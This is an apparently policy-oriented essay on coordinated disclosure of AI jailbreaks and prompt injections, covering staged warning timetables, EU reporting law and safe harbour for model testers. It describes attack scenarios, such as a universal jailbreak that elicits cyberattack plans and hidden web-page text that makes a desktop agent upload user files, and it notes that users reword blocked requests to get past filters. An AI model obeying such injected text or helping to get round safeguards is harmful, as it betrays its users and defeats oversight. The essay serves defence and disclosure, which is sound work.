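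Some of this may improve, as Anthropic has since promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks quickly and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. It is also setting up a team to watch its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. According to Fortune (2026), the company planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common playbook for responding to jailbreaks. The playbook would help most if it set the order in which people are told about a jailbreak, since the June case shows how much damage a disputed finding can do when nobody has agreed on that order.

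### Who hears first, and after how long

Three existing or proposed arrangements differ on when to disclose a model flaw that affects every API consumer. The last row shows the main remedy that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in the online magazine AI Frontiers.

| Arrangement | Who hears first | Who may hear next | Time until the public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce's policy | The developer of the affected system | Other developers and hosting platforms, if the flaw may transfer | Generally no more than 60 days for a public system |
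| Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum | Other member companies | Non-members and governments, under future plans | No set date |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | All affected developers and the relevant government bodies, at once | The public, through the finder | After a "limited embargo", with no number of days |

None of the three gives API consumers a stage of their own.

Transluce has the clearest deadline, 60 days after it notifies the developer. It will extend this only by mutual agreement with a developer that is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw.

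Transluce also reserves the right to give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with legal protection for researchers, or that has a pattern of retaliating against them. This gives developers a reason to treat finders well. But a hostile developer's API consumers, who didn't write its policy, would also lose the protection of a fix made before the flaw is public. It would be better to give even these developers short advance notice of a dangerous jailbreak, perhaps through an intermediary.

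The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has run a channel for sharing information between its member companies since March 2025. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve a filter or test a model. Without this restriction, a company would hesitate to describe its own weaknesses to a rival that could use them in advertising.

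The companies have already used the channel to exchange whole collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. But sharing is voluntary, and the Forum describes its timing only as "ongoing", so a member could share a jailbreak a day after learning of it or six months later. Two members could also hold the same finding without either knowing that the other's model is exposed.

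The Forum's membership also leaves out SpaceXAI and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models. The Forum planned to try sharing with frontier companies that aren't members. Until that works well, a finder whose jailbreak affects a non-member can't assume that telling a member is enough.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would notify companies at the same time, so none would have the advantage of being told first. If a finder gives one company 30 days before telling its rival, and the first company then announces its fix, the rival has no time to prepare its own. With simultaneous notice, both get the same 30 days, and neither has to trust the other to pass the report on. The clearinghouse would also rate the jailbreak, hold shared data for training filters and publish how long each company took to fix its models.

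Barton-Cooper and Gleave see an early version of this in FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. The tool depends on AI companies choosing to respond. A finder who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement with one company may also not be free to use it.

The drawback of a clearinghouse is that it would collect the most dangerous jailbreaks for every major model in one place. It could reduce this risk by storing the methods separately from the harmful answers and deleting material that providers no longer need for retesting. It would also have to rate reports quickly, because taking three weeks would use up most of the time in which a provider can fix a hosted model quietly.

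A coordinator would have to deal with finders who claim more than they can show. In July 2026, a claim surfaced that somebody was withholding a jailbreak that worked across several providers' models. The claim is unverified, so it is not evidence that such a jailbreak exists or that anyone suppressed it. A coordinator could test a claim like this by asking the finder to demonstrate the jailbreak on each model with harmless stand-in requests. It could then alert only the companies whose models failed, without first alarming all of them.

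### Whether to warn API consumers early

API consumers can take useful precautions before the provider has a full fix. A company whose agent can run code or send messages could require a person's approval for risky actions. It could also limit new accounts, keep logs for longer and check that its product still works on another model.

Warning developers can also help the provider find the attacker. OpenAI lets API customers attach an identifier to each of their end users, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. Many developers probably don't add these identifiers until they have a reason to, and a warning would give them a reason.

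How much an early warning helps API consumers depends on the kind of flaw. A company whose chatbot suggests recipes can do little about a jailbreak except watch for odd requests. API consumers can do much more about a prompt injection, because they decide which files and tools their agents can reach. The case for an early warning is therefore much stronger if a new injection method works against every agent built on a model.

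Against this stands the risk of a leak. If each of n recipients independently has a probability q of leaking the warning during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The two rates in this table are illustrative.

| Recipients | If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking | If each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10% |
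| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

A popular model has many thousands of API consumers. A provider that writes to all of them should expect the message to become public, since PHP's embargo leaked with far fewer recipients.

Whether a leak matters depends on what the message contains. Suppose, again for illustration, that the interim protections would prevent 30% of the misuse that would otherwise occur before a fix, and that a leaked message containing the method would make misuse ten times as common. If any leak happens immediately, the warning does more good than harm only if the chance of a leak is below about 5%. If each customer has a 0.5% chance of leaking the message, the provider could tell up to nine customers.

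Now suppose the message leaves out the method, and a leak would raise misuse by only 40%. Sending it is then barely worthwhile, even if it is certain to leak. So a provider should divide its customers into two groups. It can privately give a few dozen whose products carry the most risk slightly more detail about what to look for. Everyone else should get a message that the provider would be content to see made public.

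OpenAI already works with something like the first group, made up of API customers that handle a lot of cybersecurity work or provide coding tools. It either keeps content that its filters flag as a severe cyber risk, so that its staff can investigate, or exchanges threat information with the customer. A provider should choose such customers by what their products can do rather than by how much they spend, because otherwise a small company with a powerful agent may be the last to hear about a flaw.

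It is harder to say how much a warning without the method helps attackers. Most already assume that jailbreaks exist, and Anthropic has said publicly that somebody will probably find a universal one for Fable 5. Hearing that one exists now may still persuade people to search harder, particularly if they know which subject it covers. A hint about technique would be far worse. For example, telling customers to watch for requests hidden in very long documents would save an attacker much of the work.

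A message to all API consumers could therefore contain:

- the affected models and versions, and whether access through resellers is also affected
- the general subject, such as cyberattacks, and who is at risk
- what the provider has already changed, and which harmless requests may now fail
- steps the customer can take today, and the date of the next update

Customers have another reason to want that third item. When a provider tightens a filter without telling anyone, products break in ways their developers can't explain. A developer might then reword the blocked requests until they get through, which the provider wants to prevent.

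### A staged timetable

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a hosted model to plan and write cyberattacks. It succeeds in 60% of trials on both the current and previous versions. It also works in 30% of trials on a rival company's model, and on an open-weight model that several companies host. Nobody seems to be misusing it yet.

| Day | Who is told | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
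| 0 | The provider | The full report, through a secure channel |
| 2 | The rival, the open-weight model's developer and a government testing institute | The method and a set of test prompts, with the common dates |
| 7 | Main hosts and resellers, and a few dozen high-risk API consumers | Interim protections and warning signs, without the method |
| 21 | All other API consumers, and the public a few hours later | The affected models, the state of the fixes and what customers should do |
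| 60 | Researchers and the public | A general description of the technique, the trial results and the time each company took |

The provider gets two days alone because it can quickly check whether the report is real. A longer head start would leave the rival exposed for little benefit. The provider should also preserve its logs on day 0, because evidence of earlier misuse could otherwise be deleted while engineers work on the fix. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days for jailbreak research, and with a limit like that, the oldest evidence would start to be lost during the work.

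The provider and the finder agree at the start to consider the jailbreak fixed when its true success rate is very probably below 3%. On day 4 a temporary filter cuts the success rate from 60% to 8%. An attacker who made ten attempts would still have a 57% chance of at least one success, so it is too early to announce a fix. On day 12 a better filter lets through 2 of 300 attempts. The upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate is then about 2.4%, which meets the standard.

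The countdown to disclosure continues, though, because the filter isn't in place everywhere yet. It works badly on the previous version of the model, so on day 15 the provider blocks all advanced cyber requests to that version and tells customers that it will withdraw the version on day 40. The last reseller confirms on day 16 that the filter is in place, and the rival finishes its own fix on day 19.

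By day 21, when the public notice goes out, the current models are protected and the old version is restricted. The open-weight model still has no safer release, but the notice can name it because its hosts have had two weeks to add filters and people with their own copies can remove its refusals without this jailbreak. If a host has ignored the warning, its customers also need to know that it did.

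On day 60 the finder explains the general technique. The exact prompts and the harmful answers stay private, because the prompts still work on old copies of the open-weight model and might work on untested hosted models. Transluce also argues for holding some prompts back so that testers can use them later to check whether the fix still works.

The provider should bring the disclosure dates forward at any sign of misuse. If someone posts the method on a forum on day 9, the provider should warn all API consumers that day, even if its filter still lets through 8% of attempts. Anthropic proposes to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and a timetable shouldn't delay them.

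Requests for more time should delay only the last stage, the technical description. If the rival is struggling on day 19, waiting another 14 days to publish that description may protect its users. The public notice doesn't contain the method, so delaying it would mainly protect the rival's reputation. If naming a company would make it an obvious target, the finder could leave out its name for those 14 days and give only the number of affected companies.

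The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. The 60 days match Transluce's limit, while the public notice comes sooner than Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious software flaws. The earlier notice seems reasonable because users have nothing to install and it contains little that would help attackers. A company with one model and one filter could probably act faster. A small developer without staff on call might need longer to test a fix, but it could still send the notice on time.

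### If no full fix ever arrives

Suppose the technique exploits an ability the model needs, such as following complicated instructions across a long document. On day 21, the best filter still lets through 15% of attempts, and stricter filters make the model useless for ordinary work. Nothing suggests that another month would help.

The first four stages can stay as they are. API consumers need the day 21 notice even more than before because they will have to live with the flaw. The notice should state plainly that the mitigation is partial. Promising a fix "soon" would encourage customers to put off permanent protections, such as removing an agent's access to systems it rarely needs.

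The provider can still make the jailbreak harder to use. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, an attacker who gets ten attempts has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider detects failed attempts and bans the account after the third, the chance falls to 39% per account. Attackers can open new accounts, so bans work better when opening an account requires identification or payment. The provider could also limit the riskiest abilities to verified users, as OpenAI does with a programme that gives verified defenders more cyber help than others.

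If these measures aren't enough, the provider may have to disable the capability or withdraw the model. That decision should depend on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. The government removed all of Fable 5 over a bypass that added nothing, according to Anthropic's tests. A method that let beginners attack hospitals, and that no filter could stop, would be a much better reason to withdraw a model.

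The timetable has to change at day 60. Publishing the technique would let more people use it and put little extra pressure on a provider that has no fix to speed up. The finder should therefore withhold the technique and publish only the trial results, the subject and the fact that the flaw remains open. The provider should also keep the flaw near the top of its priority list, as Anthropic's draft severity scale allows.

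Transluce offers some support for disclosing that a flaw exists without disclosing the method for exploiting it. When it decides whether to give notice of a behavioural flaw, it considers whether a near-term fix is feasible and whether public knowledge would help people choose safer products. If nobody can fix the flaw, both considerations favour telling the public soon that it exists. Transluce's exception for dangerous information favours keeping the method private.

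A provider could use the claim that no fix is possible as an excuse for permanent secrecy, since it benefits from the claim and outsiders can't easily check it. A government institute or a clearinghouse should therefore test the claim with access to the provider's filters, and retest it every 90 days or whenever the provider releases a new model. If a later model resists the technique, the provider can move its customers to that model and set a date for withdrawing the old one. The finder could then publish the technique once the old model is withdrawn, provided it no longer works on any other provider's models.

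For an open-weight model, there may never be a safe date to publish a jailbreak. The developer can release safer versions, but people will keep sharing the old files for as long as they find them useful. The finder and the developer could agree to review the method once a year and publish it when freely available models can be used to do the same harm without a jailbreak, because keeping it secret would then protect nobody.

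## Legal duties to report and legal protection for researchers

Finders and vendors choose most disclosure deadlines themselves. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also imposed a timetable on manufacturers who learn that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of its other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

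### Three reports to the authorities

The duty applies to an "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning one that, according to reliable evidence, a malicious actor has exploited in a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer reports through one online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Latest time | Main contents |
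|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The exploited flaw and, if known, the EU countries where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Severity, impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker |

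A mitigating measure is enough to start the 14-day period for the final report, so a temporary filter on a model could start it long before a full fix is ready. Until a manufacturer has a fix or a mitigation, it has no deadline for that report, though the CSIRT can ask for interim updates.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into their update channel. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

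A researcher's private report doesn't normally trigger the reporting deadline. Recital 68, in the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts flaws found through good-faith testing. But a report does trigger the deadline if it contains convincing evidence of an attack. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers should interpret "becoming aware" in line with EU data-protection guidelines, under which a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened.

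Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says that a manufacturer may learn of a reportable problem from a customer complaint, a distributor or the press, and that the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. Support and press staff therefore need to know whom to call, including at weekends.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and how to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but a CSIRT may inform users itself if the manufacturer is too slow.

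### Hosted models and the products that call them

The Act covers a hardware or software product together with its "remote data processing". Processing on a distant server counts if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the processing software or was responsible for its development.

A model that people reach only through a website or API probably falls outside the Act, because its users don't receive a product. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, quotes the European Commission's July 2026 guidance that software that runs remotely and "is merely accessed by the user" isn't a product on that basis alone.

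The answer changes if the provider also offers an app that people install. The app is a product, it can't answer questions without the model, and the provider developed both. The Act's preamble gives a very similar example, in which a mobile app needs an API from a service that the app's manufacturer developed, and places that service within the Act's scope.

| How people reach the model | Does the Act probably apply? | Who would report |
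|---|---|---|
| The provider's website or API only | No | Nobody under this Act |
| An installed app made by the provider | Yes, to the app and the model behind it | The provider |
| Another company's installed app | To the app, but probably not to the hosted model | The app's maker, for flaws in the app |
| Another company's website | No | Nobody under this Act |
| Downloaded model files | Depends on the licence and how the developer makes money | The developer, if the Act applies |

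Many providers offer the same model through both an app and an API. If attackers exploit a flaw through the API, the provider may still have to report it, because the app contains the same flaw and the definition of active exploitation doesn't require the attack to have come through the app.

Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* distinguishes a company's own remote processing from outside dependencies, which the company must vet when its app calls someone else's model. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and share any fix it has written. If a hosted model counts as a component, forwarding jailbreak reports would become a legal duty as well as a sensible practice.

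It is less clear whether the Act's lighter rules for open-source software cover open-weight models. Those rules require a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the software, and some open-weight licences restrict use. The Act also defines software as "computer code", and it is debatable whether a file of model weights meets that definition.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), from an industry association, warned that the Act's wording on remote data processing could be read to include all the main kinds of cloud service. The Commission's guidance makes that reading less likely, but it isn't binding. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. A provider outside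 the Act may still have to report significant incidents under NIS2, a separate EU directive that applies to cloud services.

### Whether a jailbreak in use is an exploited vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. An earlier EU regulation defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to people who don't use the system. A jailbreak could therefore qualify as a vulnerability, at least as the definitions are worded.

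Active exploitation is harder to establish. Someone who jailbreaks a model from a paid account has permission to use the system but not to get around its safeguards. Read literally, the definition could cover that. But Recital 68 describes a security breach that affects users or other people and results from a malicious actor using the flaw. Three cases show how much this matters:

- A prompt injection makes an installed agent send its user's files to an attacker. This is very likely reportable, since the user has suffered a breach.
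- A criminal jailbreaks the model behind an installed app and uses the resulting code to break into a hospital. This is arguable, because the criminal used the model's flaw to prepare the attack and a different flaw to get in.
- Somebody uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon. This probably isn't reportable under the Act, because nobody's system was breached, even though it may be the most dangerous of the three.

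A provider that is unsure about the hospital case should report it. The early warning requires little information, and notifying doesn't by itself increase the provider's liability.

The Act also lets anyone report a vulnerability in a product to a CSIRT or ENISA. If someone other than the manufacturer reports that a vulnerability is being actively exploited, the CSIRT must tell the manufacturer without undue delay. This gives a finder another way to reach a provider that has sent only an automated reply.

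### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The EU AI Act has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty applies whether people use the model through an app, a website or an API.

Under Article 55, the provider must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

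Article 55 gives no number of days. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) does, counting from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

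An attack on a hospital with help from a jailbroken model could require reports under both laws, but a universal jailbreak that no attacker has used would not require a report under either, however dangerous. A provider may not learn that its model was involved in an attack until investigators examine the attacker's computer months later. These duties therefore can't replace a programme that takes jailbreak reports before anyone is hurt. Orrick reports that the Commission may later issue guidance on how the two Acts fit together.

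### A legal clock inside a private window

Suppose a provider sells an installed desktop agent. On day 0 a researcher reports that text hidden in a web page can make the agent upload the user's files, and the two agree to publish on day 60. At 10:00 on day 12 the provider's logs show that attackers have stolen files from two customers this way.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 12, 10:00 | The provider becomes aware of the attacks and starts warning affected users |
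| Day 13, 10:00 | Deadline for the early warning |
| Day 15, 10:00 | Deadline for the fuller notification |
| Day 16 | The provider makes every upload require the user's approval |
| Day 30 | Deadline for the final report, 14 days after that mitigation |
| Day 35 | The full fix is ready |
| Day 60 | The original publication date |

The legal deadlines don't require the provider to publish the method. But it would be reckless to wait until day 60 to publish it, since attackers already have it and the warning to customers may leak. The researcher can't apply a seven-day rule like Google's or Anthropic's without knowing about the attack, and the Act doesn't require the provider to tell them. The provider and the researcher should agree at the start to tell each other about any exploitation.

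Reporting also means more people know about the vulnerability. The CSIRT that first receives the notification normally passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available, so 27 national teams and ENISA could have it. If each of those 28 bodies had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 13%. The 0.5% figure is only illustrative, and government response teams may well be more careful.

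A CSIRT can delay passing on a notification in exceptional circumstances, including while a coordinated disclosure is under way. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page refers to further rules on these delays, adopted in December 2025. The provider can also reduce the danger. The notification needs to describe only the "general nature" of the exploit, so the provider should leave out working prompts. It should also mark the report as sensitive.

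### What the July 2026 guide leaves out

On 15 July 2026, CISA, the NSA and their partners published a joint guide that is the closest thing to an official template for a disclosure programme. Besides covering intake and advisories, it tells vendors to look for other flaws of the same class after a report and to alert senior managers when a class keeps recurring. It also recommends rehearsing the process with tabletop exercises and asking researchers for feedback. An organisation without enough staff can have an intermediary, such as a national response team, receive and assess its reports.

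The CISA and NSA guide never mentions AI. Its closest remark is that a robust programme can adjust to changes in the frequency and quality of submissions. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* presents the guide as timely because AI tools will find more flaws, but that is the magazine's interpretation.

This omission does little harm for software flaws found with AI, since good reports of them can go through the ordinary process, but it matters more for flaws in models. The guide's examples of prohibited testing include brute-force attacks and repeatedly accessing a system. Those prohibitions are reasonable for a login page, but a researcher may need 50 attempts to measure a jailbreak's success rate. A provider that copied the list unchanged could prohibit the testing that produces the evidence its triage team needs.

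The guide also slightly overstates EU law. It says the Cyber Resilience Act requires all suppliers operating in the EU, which it defines to include online services, to have disclosure policies. The requirement applies to manufacturers of products within the Act's scope, and only from December 2027.

### What safe harbour promises

A safe harbour is a programme's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. In CISA's sample wording, the company treats good-faith research as authorised and "will not recommend or pursue legal action related to your research". It also promises to make it known that it authorised the research if a third party sues the researcher.

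The word "authorised" matters because computer-misuse laws generally prohibit unauthorised access. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since May 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but *Policy Pulse* points out that the policy doesn't bind courts, civil litigants or states. The policy is about security flaws, and a prosecutor might not see a jailbreak as one.

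US copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, which can include software. The government reviews exemptions every three years and has granted one for security research. In 2024 it refused one for research into the trustworthiness of AI, largely because it concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from providers' control over their services and not from section 1201. *Policy Pulse* says campaigners want to try again in the next round, which it lists for October 2027. If that conclusion is correct, even a successful request wouldn't stop a provider from closing a researcher's account.

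The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 had no statutory defence for security researchers as of May 2026. The CyberUp Campaign wants one based on four tests: whether the benefit outweighed the harm, whether the action was proportionate, what the researcher intended, and whether they were competent. A campaign briefing summarised by *Policy Pulse* lists the United States among the countries that have already secured legal protections. This seems to overstate the US protection, since prosecutors there can change their policy without a vote in Congress.

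The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't protect researchers in the EU from legal action either. Its preamble only encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability.

### Why the promise may not cover model testing

Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in roughly a third of 168 policies from AI vendors. The share was 67% among policies that mention AI, but only 18% among those that don't. These clauses normally protect only research that follows the policy, and few of the policies accept jailbreak reports.

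In the disclosure policy it used on HackerOne until May, Anthropic (2026) promised not to take legal action over good-faith research "in accordance with this Policy", with Anthropic as the sole judge of good faith. The policy excluded adversarial testing of models, so a researcher who sent a jailbreak to Anthropic's separate address couldn't be sure that the promise covered the testing behind it.

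HackerOne introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its own AI systems as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid it. The exemptions are the main improvement, because a person who jailbreaks a model from their own account is probably more likely to break a contract than a hacking law. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's old programme lists the general safe harbour as active but leaves the field for the AI safe harbour blank. The blank doesn't mean that Anthropic refused to adopt it, so researchers should ask before they start testing.

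No company can authorise everything a test might produce. In the UK, for example, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence, and a researcher who kept a model's bomb-making instructions might have to prove a reasonable excuse. Written permission from the provider would help the researcher prove this but wouldn't guarantee success.

### Account bans

For many researchers, losing an account is a more immediate threat than a lawsuit. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and Reid Southen describe how the image generator Midjourney banned Southen after he reported that it reproduced film images, and banned him again when he opened a new account. Their work concerned copyright, but a ban also stops safety researchers from finishing their trials or checking whether a fix works.

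Measures that slow attackers down make this worse. If a jailbreak works 15% of the time and the provider bans accounts after three failed attempts, a researcher will lose each account after three or four attempts on average. They would need about ten accounts to run 35 trials, and opening those accounts would probably break the provider's rules too.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "technical" safe harbour to protect good-faith researchers from suspension, alongside a legal one. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a broader system for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. It would include standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers, disclosure programmes with a wide scope and legal protection, and shared infrastructure that sends each report to everyone it may affect. Standard reports would save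 triagers time, but legal protection has to come first, because people who fear a ban or a lawsuit may not run the tests.

### The providers' case for limits

Providers have good reasons not to promise protection to everyone who claims to be a researcher. A criminal looking for a working jailbreak sends prompts similar to an honest tester's, and could claim to be a researcher after being caught. If the provider had to investigate before every suspension, some attackers would get hours of extra access. Successful tests also produce harmful answers, which a researcher might store carelessly or publish.

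These arguments support setting conditions, which most providers could do fairly easily. Anthropic's old policy asked security testers to create accounts with a special HackerOne email address and to add their HackerOne name to each request. A similar system for model testing would let the provider's filters identify requests from registered researchers. Attackers could copy the name, so the provider would have to tie it to a verified account.

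Registration excludes people who want to stay anonymous and tends to favour those backed by a university or company. An intermediary could vouch for researchers without revealing their names to the provider. Anyone who finds a jailbreak by accident should also be able to report it without registering.

A provider could adapt the following text with its lawyers:

> You may test the safeguards of the models listed below from an account registered with us for research. If you follow these rules, we will treat your testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, and waive any of our terms that would forbid it. You may repeat a test as often as you need to measure its success rate, up to the limit on your account. Use harmless stand-in requests where possible, and share dangerous answers only through our secure reporting channel. We will not close your account for jailbreak attempts alone.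 If our systems suspend it by mistake, a person will review your appeal within three business days. We may withdraw this permission if we find evidence of misuse, but not because you reported a flaw or disagreed with us about its severity. We cannot authorise unlawful acts or the testing of other companies' systems.

The limit on attempts replaces a general ban on repeated access, and the provider can raise it for someone who needs 300 trials to check a fix. The appeal matters because automated filters will sometimes suspend honest testers despite the policy. The provider can still act immediately against an account that starts attacking real targets. A company that only uses someone else's model can't offer these terms for the model itself, but it can use CISA's wording for its own product and ask the provider to register the researcher.
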